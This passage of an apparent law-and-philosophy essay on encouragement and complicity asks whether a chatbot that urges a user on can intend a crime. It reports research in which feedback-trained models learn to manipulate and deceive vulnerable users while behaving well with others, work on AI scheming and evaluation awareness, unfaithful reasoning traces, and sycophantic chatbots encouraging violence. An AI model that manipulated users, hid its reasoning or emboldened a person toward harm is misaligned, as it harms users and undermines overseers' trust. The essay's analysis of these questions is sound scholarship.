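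Under section 210.5, a person who purposely aids or solicits a suicide commits a serious felony if his conduct causes a suicide or an attempt, and a misdemeanour if it does not. The seriousness of the American offence therefore depends on whether the words had any effect, which is irrelevant to guilt in England. The Code allows a homicide conviction only where someone purposely causes a suicide by force, duress or deception. Massachusetts did not apply that limit in *Commonwealth v. Carter*.

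The US Supreme Court reduced the difference between purpose and knowledge in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Three people went to a park to sell marijuana, a buyer ran off with it, and one of the sellers fired a gun. Federal prosecutors said that Rosemond had either fired it or been an accessory to the offence of using a gun in a drug deal. Justice Elena Kagan held that an accessory must intend the whole crime, including the use of the gun, so Rosemond had to know about the gun early enough to have a realistic chance of backing out. But she also held that a person who actively takes part in a criminal scheme, with full knowledge of its extent and character, intends that scheme, even if he is unhappy that it involves a gun.

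Kagan expressly left open the case of an incidental helper, such as a gun dealer who knows that his customer is a criminal and does not care what the customer does. A friend who offers a few approving words is hard to classify because he is not a partner in the enterprise but is more personally involved than the dealer.

### Why Minnesota could not ban encouragement

A prosecution in the United States can fail even when intention is proved, as the Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) shows. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, frequented suicide websites and urged people he met there to kill themselves. Two of them, Mark Drybrough and Nadia Kajouji, died by suicide. State law made it a crime to "intentionally advise, encourage, or assist another in taking the other's own life", as quoted in JURIST's *Minnesota high court reverses conviction for encouraging suicide*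 (2014). Melchert-Dinkel argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

American courts let governments punish a few categories of speech fairly freely, including fraud, incitement to imminent lawless action, and speech that is integral to a crime. The state's court of appeals had relied on the last category. According to FindLaw, the court considered such words integral both to the crime of assisting suicide and to suicide itself, which the state opposes as a matter of public policy.

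The supreme court rejected this. Suicide is not a crime in Minnesota, so it could not be the crime that Melchert-Dinkel's words were part of or incited. For the same reason, someone who encourages suicide is not an accessory, and his words fall outside the exception that would normally cover an accessory's words. The court also did not regard what Melchert-Dinkel had written as fraud.

A state may still punish speech outside these categories if its law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Justice Anderson, who wrote the opinion, accepted that preserving life is such an interest and upheld the ban on assisting suicide, but struck out "advises" and "encourages". According to Bloomberg Law's *Helping Someone Kill Himself Is Illegal* (2014), the court reasoned that banning advice and encouragement would make general discussions of suicide criminal. The court sent the case back because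 the trial judge had not decided whether Melchert-Dinkel had assisted anyone. Justia's *Minnesota Court Rules First Amendment Protects Encouraging Suicide* (2014) reports that a dissenting judge would not have allowed even the charge of assisting against a defendant who had only spoken.

The reasoning is open to question, because the law applied only to people who acted intentionally and in relation to another person's suicide. A philosopher who defends the right to die in a lecture does not obviously fall within it. Still, an American court protected words spoken with exactly the state of mind that makes them criminal in England. Accessory law treats assistance and encouragement as equivalent routes to guilt, but the decision leaves assistance much easier to punish.

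### Reasons for requiring intention

One reason for requiring intention is that the principal makes his own choice. A person who pushes a boulder down a hill causes whatever damage it does, but a person who urges a friend to push it relies on the friend's decision. The law normally treats a sane adult's free decision as his own act, not as something another person caused. In an influential 1985 essay, the American criminal-law scholar Sanford Kadish used this to explain why complicity exists as a separate doctrine. If the encourager does not cause the crime, something else must connect him to it, and his intention to further the principal's decision is the natural candidate. This reason is weaker when the principal is a child or seriously mentally ill. Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day 2021, so respect for his free choice would be an odd reason to excuse an encourager.

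Freedom of speech is another reason to require intention rather than foresight alone. People write songs about killing, argue for assisted dying, and tell their sisters that a cheating husband deserves whatever he gets. Most of them could foresee that someone might act on their words. If foresight were enough, novelists would have to avoid writing anything that might prompt their most disturbed readers to act. The argument is strongest for publications and weakest for a private remark to a person who has just announced a plan, because the speaker then knows who is listening and loses little by choosing his words carefully.

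Words are also more ambiguous than physical help, such as supplying a crowbar. "You've got this" might refer to a man's criminal plan, his courage or the job he mentioned a minute earlier. Without an intention requirement, a speaker might be liable for whatever meaning his listener took from his words. A recklessness standard would solve part of this problem, because a speaker who never noticed the dangerous reading would not be reckless. But a speaker who noticed it, thought it unlikely and turned out to be wrong could still be convicted if the jury found his judgment unreasonable.

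Lawyers also appeal to fair labelling, the principle that the name of an offence should reflect what the offender did. An accessory to murder is legally a murderer, and in England an adult convicted of murder receives a mandatory life sentence. Hughes and Toulson complained that the judges who made and confirmed the *Chan Wing-Siu* rule had turned manslaughter into murder without considering labelling or fairness in sentencing. They also thought it anomalous that an accessory could be guilty of murder with a lower mental element than the killer needed. These are good reasons for not calling a reckless encourager a murderer, but they don't count against creating a separate, lesser offence with its own name.

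### Recklessness as an alternative

The law has not always required intention. Sir Michael Foster, a judge whose book of 1762 became a standard authority, thought that someone who advised a robbery was also an accessory to a killing committed during it if the killing was a probable consequence of the advice, whether or not the adviser intended it. English courts moved away from this rule during the nineteenth century. Some American states still apply a version of it, and others use a standard between Foster's and Hand's. In Washington State, for example, a person who encourages a crime is an accomplice if he knows that his words will promote it.

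Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 requires only recklessness. It is an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as directly or indirectly encouraging members of the public to commit, prepare or instigate acts of terrorism. The publisher must intend the statement to encourage such acts or be reckless about whether it will. Nobody need have acted on it. A publisher who did not intend to encourage terrorism has a defence if he can show that the statement did not express his views or have his endorsement, and that this was clear in the circumstances. This defence protects a newspaper reporting a terrorist's speech.

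Critics have objected to the section's breadth, particularly because indirect encouragement includes some glorification of past attacks. But English law evidently has no settled principle against punishing reckless encouragement. The section also avoids the labelling problem, because a person convicted under it is guilty of encouraging terrorism, not of carrying out an attack. It covers only statements made to the public, so even a reckless remark to one friend falls outside it.

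Kadish made the best-known general case for extending liability in *Reckless Complicity* (1997), and it rests mainly on consistency. One man fires a rifle into woodland, aware that there may be walkers there. Another hands a loaded rifle to a furious friend, aware that the friend may shoot his neighbour. Both knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk with someone else's life. If a walker dies, the man who fired is guilty of a homicide offence based on recklessness. The man who handed over his rifle can hardly defend himself by saying that his friend chose to shoot, because that choice was the danger he ignored. The friend's free choice may explain why he did not cause the death in the usual sense, but it is not a reason to treat him as innocent.

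The usual reply is that liability for recklessness would burden people going about their ordinary business. Shopkeepers sell knives, landlords let rooms and friends listen to one another's grievances, and all of them will sometimes suspect that the other person is planning a crime. A supporter of reckless complicity can answer that recklessness covers only unjustified risks, and that selling kitchen knives is justified. But a jury decides what was justified after the harm is done, while the shopkeeper has to guess its decision before he makes the sale. If he can avoid liability only by refusing customers who look suspicious, he will turn away many innocent people.

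The reply is stronger for words than for lending a rifle, which anyone can decline to do. A friend who has to avoid every remark that might sound supportive will probably end up avoiding the conversation, and a person planning something terrible is better off with friends who keep talking to him.

### The same words from four friends

Owen has lost his job at a jeweller's shop and plans to break in on Sunday night and take the watches. He tells a friend on the phone that he is afraid of losing his nerve, and the friend answers, "Yes, you can do it." Four friends who differ in what they intend or know might each have said this.

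- Anna has heard the whole plan. She hates the jeweller and wants Owen to rob him.
- Ben has also heard the plan and believes that Owen will carry it out. He would be just as happy if Owen dropped it, but Owen sounds miserable and Ben wants to please him.
- Carla knows only that Owen is doing "something big" at the shop on Sunday. She suspects a burglary and doesn't ask.
- Dev is watching football with the phone on speaker. He notices an anxious tone and says something kind.

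Some of the rules concern suicide, self-harm or terrorism. The table applies each of those to a friend who has the same state of mind about the act the rule concerns.

| Rule | Anna wants it | Ben knows, and wants to please | Carla suspects | Dev is not listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R v Jogee*, if Owen commits the burglary | Guilty | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| *Serious Crime Act 2007*, section 44 | Guilty | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
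| The same Act, sections 45 and 46 | Guilty if she believes he will go ahead | Guilty if he believes his words will encourage Owen | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| *Peoni* and Model Penal Code 2.06, if Owen commits the burglary | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Model Penal Code 5.02 | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| *Rosemond*, if Owen commits the crime | Guilty | Left open | Not guilty | Not guilty |
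| *Suicide Act 1961*, section 2, and *Online Safety Act 2023*, section 184 | Guilty | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Model Penal Code 210.5 | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Minnesota law on suicide since *Melchert-Dinkel* | Not guilty unless the words assist | Not guilty unless the words assist | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Terrorism Act 2006, section 1, if the words are a public statement encouraging terrorism | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty if she unreasonably took a risk she was aware of | Not guilty |
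| Reckless complicity, if Owen commits the burglary | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty if the risk was serious and unjustified | Not guilty |

Ben is probably guilty in England because he chose to please Owen by giving him confidence, and a person intends the means he chooses as well as the end. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), one of the cases behind *Jogee*, the judge remarked that a man who sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accessory even if he cares only about his profit. Ben is in a similar position, except that he wanted gratitude instead of money. He would have a better defence if he thought that Owen's mind was made up and said the words only to get off the phone. A jury would then have to decide whether he foresaw the effect on Owen as virtually certain. If it acquitted him of intending to encourage a burglary, he might still be guilty under section 45, but there would be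 no such alternative offence if Owen had been talking about suicide.

Carla's position depends on what she was thinking besides her suspicion. If she hoped he would go through with it whether or not it was burglary, a jury could find that she intended to encourage whichever crime within that range he had in mind, as in *Maxwell*. If she simply preferred not to know, her suspicion is some evidence of intention but probably not enough.

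Dev was a careless friend, but none of these rules makes that a crime. English and American law disagree most clearly over Ben. He is also the friend a sycophantic model most resembles, at least from the outside, because he approved of the plan in order to please the person who told him about it.

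## Whether a model's encouraging words can carry an intention

Suppose Owen has nobody to ring, so he tells a chatbot about the burglary and his nerves, and it replies, "Yes, you can do it." Anna, Ben, Carla and Dev all used those words, and their guilt depended on what each intended or knew. Asking the same about the chatbot assumes that it can intend or know things, which many people deny. Others define intention by how behaviour depends on its results, and by that definition a machine might have intentions whatever is going on inside it. A third view is that the intention belongs to a character the model is playing.

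### Whether software can want anything

In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Sheppard (2026), a Californian criminal defence specialist, discusses the shooting at Florida State University. By her account, the gunman had asked ChatGPT earlier that day how the country would react to an attack and when the student union was busiest. She thinks a person who gave him the same answers would be an accomplice to murder, but she argues that a program gives its help "without any stake or intent to further the user's goals".

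She relies on *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case. Lauria ran a telephone answering service, knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, and treated them like any other customers as long as they paid their bills. The court held that his knowing help was not criminal because he did not intend to further their offences and had no stake in them.

A stake in a crime is different from an intention to further it, though, and matters mainly as evidence of that intention. If Lauria had charged the prostitutes double, a jury could have inferred that he wanted their trade to prosper. People also encourage crimes they have nothing to gain from. A stranger on a forum who tells Owen to go ahead will get none of the watches and may never learn what happened, but he is still guilty if he meant to embolden Owen. When a human speaker says "do it", the words themselves are evidence of intention,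 but Lauria never urged a customer to do anything, so the court had to look for other evidence of what he wanted.

Without the stake, Sheppard's argument depends on the claim that software cannot want anything. She supports this claim with ChatGPT's explanation that it forms no goals and only simulates helping. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on authorship in law, similarly quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no intentions. These statements are poor evidence, because if a model's sentences never express anything it thinks, its denials don't either. Developers can also train a model to describe itself in a particular way. Sarai's account of itself to Chail also changed within a day.

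Sheppard also compares a chatbot to an animal or a young child, neither of which criminal law can reach. But a dog wants food, and a four-year-old who shouts "hit him!" at his brother means to urge him on. The child is exempt because he is too young to be responsible, although he may have had the intention that an adult would need to be guilty. So whether a model can intend something is a separate question from whether it would make sense to convict it.

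A stronger reason for the denial is that a model works by computing probabilities for the next fragment of text, a description that includes no goal. Cooper and colleagues remark in passing that models "lack intent or feeling". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the more careful conclusion that there is no strong evidence of genuine agency or intentionality in them. In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something, and it is easily confused with intention. The philosopher Grindrod has argued that a model's words can be about the world, because the model produces them by using a correspondence between its internal states and things outside it. Even if he is right, it does not follow that the model means anything. The "it" in the chatbot's reply could refer to the burglary without the chatbot intending that reference.

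Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the related idea that models, like printing presses, only pass on what people have written. On this view, "yes, you can do it" is borrowed from the many people who have typed such things, and Owen might as well have found it in a library book. They defend the comparison even for new sentences, which can inherit their meaning from older text. But they note that a model sometimes coins a name for a new thing and keeps using it, which is a difficulty for the comparison because no earlier writer can have meant that thing. The printing-press view can more easily explain the chatbot's "it", which can get its reference from Owen's own message.

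A model that predicts text could still want things. A chess program only computes numbers, but a player who supposes that it wants to protect its queen will predict its moves quite well. Some philosophers think that wanting something is little more than being predictable in this way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses Robert Stalnaker's account, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The paper finds that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires on almost every theory it considers. Dung and Thormann (2026) use the term "inflationists" for philosophers who explain a model's abilities by its mental states, and report that some inflationists credit current models with full intentional agency.

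A chatbot that answers one message is a less convincing candidate for having intentions than an agent that pursues a plan for days. Theories like Stalnaker's also require little for something to count as having a desire, and a court might doubt that a desire in this minimal sense is the kind that matters in criminal law.

English law offers little help because its judges have avoided defining intention. In a 1985 case, Lord Bridge advised trial judges not to elaborate on the word and to leave its meaning to the jury's good sense. Ashton (2021) observes in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that people are competent to judge what other people know and foresee because they share so much experience, an advantage they don't have with an algorithm.

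### Definitions that a machine could meet

Ashton therefore drew up definitions from the case law that do not presuppose a human mind. An agent directly intends a result if it satisfies four conditions:

- it could have acted differently;
- it was able to observe or infer the result;
- it could foresee, by its own estimate, that its action might cause the result;
- it aimed at the result, either explicitly or implicitly.

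An implicit aim requires only that the agent could foresee that another available option was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this by pointing out that courts infer aims from choices. For example, nobody would believe a man who fired a loaded gun at someone's head and then denied that harming them was his aim.

Taken literally, however, the clause covers too much. It implies that someone who goes to the dentist directly intends the pain, because he could have stayed at home, which was less likely to hurt. Ashton himself classes that pain as a side effect. It also implies that the chatbot intended the burglary if it could foresee that asking Owen to think again was less likely to lead to one. By the same reasoning, Ben would be guilty, as would anyone else who knowingly makes a crime slightly more likely.

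Under Ashton's more discriminating definition of oblique intent, a side effect counts as intended if the agent thinks it almost certain to follow from either the action or the success of the agent's aim. In his example, a man puts an unreliable bomb on an aeroplane for the insurance money. The bomb will probably fail, but if his plan succeeds the passengers will almost certainly die, so he obliquely intends their deaths. A kind word, or Owen's pleasure in it, might be almost certain to make him feel braver, but neither is almost certain to lead to a burglary.

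*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases its definition of intention on what the agent would have done if the action had made no difference to the outcome. For example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it if it could not affect Sibella. Under this definition, which covers purpose but not oblique intention, he intends to kill only Rufus, even if he is virtually certain that the bomb will kill Sibella too.

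Their simple question gets the wrong answer if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and either death would make the bomb worth planting. He would still have planted it if Rufus alone had been safe, or Sibella alone, which seems to show that he intended neither death. To avoid this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of outcomes that together explain his choice.

### One formula, applied to Owen's message

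Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined that definition. Their idea is that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be as happy to leave the watering can in the shed, so making them grow is what she intends. In symbols, the central condition is:

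$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{U\in\mathcal{U}}U\right]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum_{U\in\mathcal{U}}U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right]$$

Here π is the policy the agent follows, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, and π̂ is a policy it could have followed instead. U measures how well things turn out by the agent's own standards, and E averages over all the circumstances the agent thinks possible. Y is the outcome under examination. The left-hand side is what the agent gains by following π. The right-hand side is what it would gain by following π̂ if, only in the circumstances W, Y kept the value it would have had under π. If the right-hand side is at least as large as the left, Y explains the choice. Ward and colleagues also require Y and W to be as small as possible, which rules out side effects and coincidences.

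To apply this to Owen, suppose the chatbot can either encourage him or ask him to think again. Suppose also that its training has left it with the single aim of pleasing him, so that it scores 1 if he is pleased with the reply and 0 if he is not. Owen is in one of ten equally likely moods. In four of them either reply would please him, in five only encouragement would, and in one neither would. He will commit the burglary in five moods whatever the reply is, in one more only if encouraged, and in the other four with neither reply.

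Encouragement pleases Owen in nine moods out of ten, so the left-hand side is 0.9. The cautious reply pleases him in only four, so it would score 0.4. To test whether the chatbot intends the burglary, we suppose that it gives the cautious reply but the burglary happens exactly as if it had encouraged him. Owen is still pleased in only four moods, so the right-hand side is 0.4. Because this is less than 0.9, the chatbot does not intend the burglary, and it would have encouraged him even if doing so could not have led to one.

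If Owen were guaranteed to be pleased in the five moods where this depended on the reply, the cautious reply would score 0.9, the same as the encouraging one. No smaller set of moods would make the scores equal, so the chatbot intends to please him. A different chatbot that scored 1 for a burglary would get 0.6 by encouraging him and 0.5 by urging caution. Guaranteeing the burglary in the one mood where the reply mattered would remove that difference, so this chatbot does intend the burglary, although Owen would see the same five words from either chatbot.

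English law, however, requires an intention to encourage, so the relevant outcome is Owen becoming braver. Whether the chatbot intended that depends on why encouragement pleases him. If he simply likes the warm tone, the cautious reply still scores 0.4 when his courage is guaranteed, and his courage is a side effect. If he is pleased only because he feels braver, the cautious reply scores 0.9 once his courage is guaranteed, and emboldening him was the chatbot's means of pleasing him.

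Ward and colleagues count the means to an intended end as intended, as lawyers do. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court found that he intended to corrupt a public official, because his plan required it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that aims only to win approval could intend to encourage a burglary without intending that anyone commit one. If this functional intention counted in law, it might satisfy *Jogee*, but it would not satisfy *Peoni*, in which Judge Hand required the accessory to want the crime to succeed.

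The formula doesn't fit the law of encouragement exactly. Ward and colleagues prove that, on their definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision was a cause of it, at least in the agent's own model of the world. In the five moods in which Owen will go ahead regardless, even the malevolent chatbot does not intentionally cause the burglary. Anna would still be guilty in those cases, because English law does not require encouragement to make a difference.

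Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention. They start with how much the action raised the chance of the outcome compared with an alternative, and reduce the result if the alternative would have been burdensome. Encouraging Owen raises the chance of a burglary from 0.5 to 0.6, so if both replies are equally burdensome, the degree of blame is 0.1 for both chatbots. They also allow the calculation to use the probabilities an agent should have assigned, as with a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug. That brings their measure closer to negligence than to intention.

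### Finding out what a real system aims at

The calculation depends on made-up scores. Nobody can read a language model's values directly from the model, and the developer's training objective is not a safe guide to them either. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, because it had learned to go right even though it was rewarded for getting coins. Other agents, trained with coins in varied places, did pursue the coin. A model rewarded for users' approval might likewise have learned to aim at something that only accompanied approval in training, such as agreeing with the user's last message.

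Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of their test that does not require knowing the agent's goals. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent's behaviour changes. They tried this on GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 advised him to take the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek medical help.

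In another trial, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped hinting once the user had mentioned bananas, and kept hinting if the user mentioned apples instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it worked towards "monkey" first, and wrote out that plan when asked for its reasoning.

These demonstrations use single exchanges, so they show that the behaviour can occur but give little evidence of how often it does. The heart-attack case also has a simpler explanation. The right advice changes once an ambulance is coming, and a printed first-aid chart with a branch for that situation would "adapt" in the same way. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition could apply to a very wide range of systems. They think it fits best where a system reliably adapts its behaviour to get the best result,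 and they argue that GPT-4 does so approximately.

One of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a set of French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive and named it. Read naively, the result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped helping once he no longer needed to be taught. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the material until the user named it, or that the name may have led it to favour caution over helpfulness. Anyone who tested a chatbot's reply to Owen by adding "I've already done it" would face the same problem. A colder reply might mean that the chatbot had aimed to bring about the burglary, or only that the word "done" made the message look more like a confession.

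A better experiment would vary which answers would please Owen. He could write that he will be grateful for an honest answer, whatever it is. If the chatbot then told him to think again, its original reply had probably depended on pleasing him.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on the ratings of simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation or harmful encouragement, and the models learned to provide it. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. This is quite strong evidence of a functional intention to gain approval, since the replies changed with what would earn it. It is not evidence that the models aimed to harm users, and the experiment does not show how often commercial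 models behave this way with real people.

Later writers have warned against reading too much into such results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals, with earlier attempts to teach apes language. It argues that researchers in both fields have been quick to describe behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. This criticism applies more strongly to a striking transcript than to a controlled comparison, in which the experimenter changes one thing and the behaviour changes in response.

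Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose rating whole systems. Evaluators would give a system 0 to 4 points for each of five traits (purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence over time and coherence) and average the scores. The paper's hypothetical contract-drafting assistant scores about 3.0, in the second-highest of five bands. Chiappetta and Mahari stress that a developer can lower the score, for instance by limiting the system's memory. A companion app that remembers months of conversation would presumably score higher than a chatbot that forgets the user when the window closes.

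Chiappetta and Mahari describe the scale as unvalidated and intend it for deciding how much supervision a system needs. The scale would be of limited use in a prosecution, because a court must decide what intention, if any, lay behind one particular reply. Anna is highly purposeful, but if she had said the words while thinking about something else, she would have had no more intention than Dev.

A reply also doesn't need long deliberation to be intentional. People often encourage one another without thinking first. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that machines which act without explicit planning can have this quick kind of intention. It notes that the law treats a killing in sudden loss of control as less culpable, but not as innocent. A friend who blurts out "go on, do it" has still urged Owen on, and a chatbot's reply is not excused by its speed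 either.

### Intentions that belong to a character

The banana game also shows that a single line of instructions can give a model an aim, and a different line would have given it a different one. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They distinguish the simulator, which is the model together with the software that samples from it, from the characters it can produce. A chatbot's friendly assistant is one such character, and Sarai was another. They write that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down", because they do not think there is a real self underneath the characters.

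*Lessons from a Chimp* similarly compares the model to an actor who can play an autocrat or a gangster on request and improvise convincingly. Someone who watched him threaten another character would not conclude that he was violent. If the comparison holds, the chatbot's "yes, you can do it" is a line that suits a supportive friend, and only that fictional friend wants Owen to succeed.

A fictional intention cannot satisfy the legal rule by itself. Iago intends to destroy Othello, but no one would prosecute the actor playing him for that. But playing a part does not automatically protect the performer. An undercover officer who urges a burglar on is playing an accomplice, but he means the burglar to take his words seriously. An actor on stage has no such intention towards his audience, who know they are watching a play. The question for a human performer is therefore whether he means the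 listener to be emboldened in real life.

With a chatbot, it is hard to identify the performer. The simulator has no part in the friendship with Owen and perhaps no view about him. Claiming that the simulator means him to take the words seriously would bring back the question of whether a model can mean anything, which the role-play account was supposed to avoid.

Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* begins with a similar puzzle. Widely accepted theories imply that a chatbot's output is meaningless, because nobody produces it intending to communicate, yet people rely on chatbots in customer service and healthcare, sometimes sensibly. Owen can treat the supportive friend as a fiction and still come away with more courage, but by Christmas Day Chail was not treating Sarai as a fiction.

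Shanahan and colleagues think that once a chatbot's role-play has real effects, through its user or through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot". That is right as far as safety is concerned, because a system that plays a manipulator well enough will manipulate people. It is less clear that a criminal court could take the same view, since it needs that difference to distinguish an actor reciting words of encouragement from an accessory who means them.

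The role-play account is compatible with functional intention, although people often present them as rivals. Ward and colleagues' test depends on how replies change with outcomes, so a role-played aim passes it as easily as a real one, provided that the model stays in character. If an operator instructs a companion character to keep the user devoted, and its replies change whenever his devotion is in doubt, the character's aim is also the system's functional intention. But if the model drops the character when the user rephrases a message, or a second sample from the same model produces a friend who begs Owen not to go, there is little reason to ascribe any lasting aim to the system.

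### Knowing about the plan without aiming at it

Sheppard denies that ChatGPT wants anything, but she writes without hesitation that it "knows" it is advising a mass shooter. Knowledge is much easier to argue for than purpose. The chatbot computes its reply from text that includes Owen's message about the shop, and if he asked it to summarize the conversation, the summary would mention the burglary. In a functional sense, the chatbot has the information and can use it.

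Models can also infer facts that a user never states. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activity of a chat model and found an estimate of the user's age, gender, education and social class. When they altered the estimate, the model's replies changed. This shows that a model can represent something about its user and act on it. A model might similarly represent that a user is desperate or in danger, although these experiments did not test for that. Even if it does, the representation would not show what the model aims to do, since a doctor and a blackmailer may both notice that a man is frightened.

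The word "know" needs caution even here. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model's beliefs are far less stable than a person's or an animal's and change easily with context. It also argues that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play along. Ben either believes Owen's plan when he hears it or doesn't, but the chatbot may treat the same plan as fact in one conversation and as the opening of a crime story in the next.

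Being able to answer a question is also different from having had the answer in mind. *Lessons from a Chimp* discusses a study titled "Language models often know when they are being evaluated", in which researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance. But a model that can identify an evaluation when asked may not use that information when nobody asks. If a prosecutor got a chatbot to agree, months later, that Owen's message described a burglary, this would prove only that the chatbot can recognise a description of one.

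Reasoning traces, the intermediate text that many recent models write before they answer, seem to offer more direct evidence. If a model wrote in its trace that Owen was planning a crime and then encouraged him anyway, it would be hard to argue that it had missed the plan. However, a trace can leave out what actually influenced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints to exam questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent.

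A reasoning trace that mentions the user's risk is therefore fairly good evidence that the information was available to the model, but the lack of a mention proves little. A sentence about motives, such as "I should make him feel supported", is some evidence of an aim. But training has shaped the trace as well as the reply, so the experimenter would still have to check whether the model's behaviour changes when the stated aim is already met.

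If the law could treat a chatbot as a person, evidence that it represented Owen's plan as real and its own reply as encouraging might prove most of what a conviction requires under section 45 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*. The same evidence would prove much less under the *Suicide Act 1961*, which requires intention, not just belief. A model might accurately represent that a user is suicidal and still aim only to be agreeable. It would then lack the required intention, unless emboldening the user was its means of being agreeable or it estimated that its reply was virtually certain to embolden him.

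### Prosecuting the functional equivalent of a guilty mind

Sheppard thinks that present law cannot reach a chatbot, and she is unhappy with that result. She proposes letting prosecutors rely on the functional equivalent of mens rea when a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and still generates responses that unequivocally aid it. She hopes this would give governments stronger enforcement powers than regulation alone. She leaves open whom the courts would punish and how.

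Her proposal requires only knowledge, whereas the rule she takes from *Lauria* requires an intention to further the crime. Lauria knew what his customers were doing and helped them anyway, so her proposal would make a machine in his position guilty even though he was not. There may be good reasons to hold machines to a stricter standard than people, but doing so changes the mental element. An equivalent of purpose would need something like the test of Ward and colleagues, under which a chatbot that aimed only at approval would usually not count as intending the crime.

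Another objection is that a model is not a legal person. As Chiappetta and Mahari note, it can hold no rights and owe no duties, so a court cannot summon it. Legislatures have created artificial persons before, which weakens this objection. Companies can commit crimes, and Ashton takes corporate offences as a sign that the law can adapt mens rea to something other than a single human being. But he also points out that companies consist of people who have intentions of their own. Unlike a model, a company also has money to pay a fine and directors who want to avoid one.

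The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has nonetheless argued that an AI system could be directly liable. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, explains that the argument is easiest for offences of strict liability. A self-driving car that breaks the speed limit, for example, has done everything the offence requires. The argument is much harder for encouragement, which depends almost entirely on the mental element. Direct liability would also bring defences. Kingston asks whether a malfunctioning program could plead something like insanity, and whether one infected by a virus could plead something like coercion or intoxication. The chatbot's defence might also include the fact that Owen had talked it into the reply over several weeks.

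Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch offer a reason for blaming a machine whether or not it has inner experience. As Ashton reports their view, people are criminally culpable when their conduct shows too little regard for legally protected interests. An AI system that had goals, gathered information, formed strategies and was aware of its legal obligations could show the same disregard by breaching those obligations. But failing to follow an instruction shows disregard only if the system was able to take the instruction seriously. A chatbot that encouraged Owen despite instructions never to encourage crime would therefore not necessarily have shown disregard, because the instructions may only have had too little effect on it.

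Even a model that met every condition would be an odd thing to punish. Prison makes no sense for a file that can run in thousands of places at once, and a fine would fall on the company that owns it. Those who think punishment is deserved suffering would need to know whether a model can suffer, and functional intention is defined to leave that question open. A threat of punishment could deter a model only if it changed the model's replies, and a developer can change them more reliably by retraining the model.

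Courts might still want to take a dangerous model out of use, but that does not require a conviction. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update without anyone having to show that the model intended harm. A conviction would add public condemnation. Ashton suspects that people will care a good deal about the purpose behind a machine's harmful act, but he thinks only proper surveys could establish whether that purpose affects how much they blame the machine.

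Some lawyers would rather not look for the machine's intention at all. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions and would judge them by objective standards. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, points out that contract law already interprets someone's words as a reasonable listener would. That works for contracts because the law protects the listener's reliance on what he heard. But Owen has no claim to protection for relying on the chatbot's support for his burglary, and the jeweller, who does need protection, never saw the message.

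## Whether the developer's state of mind can stand in for the model's

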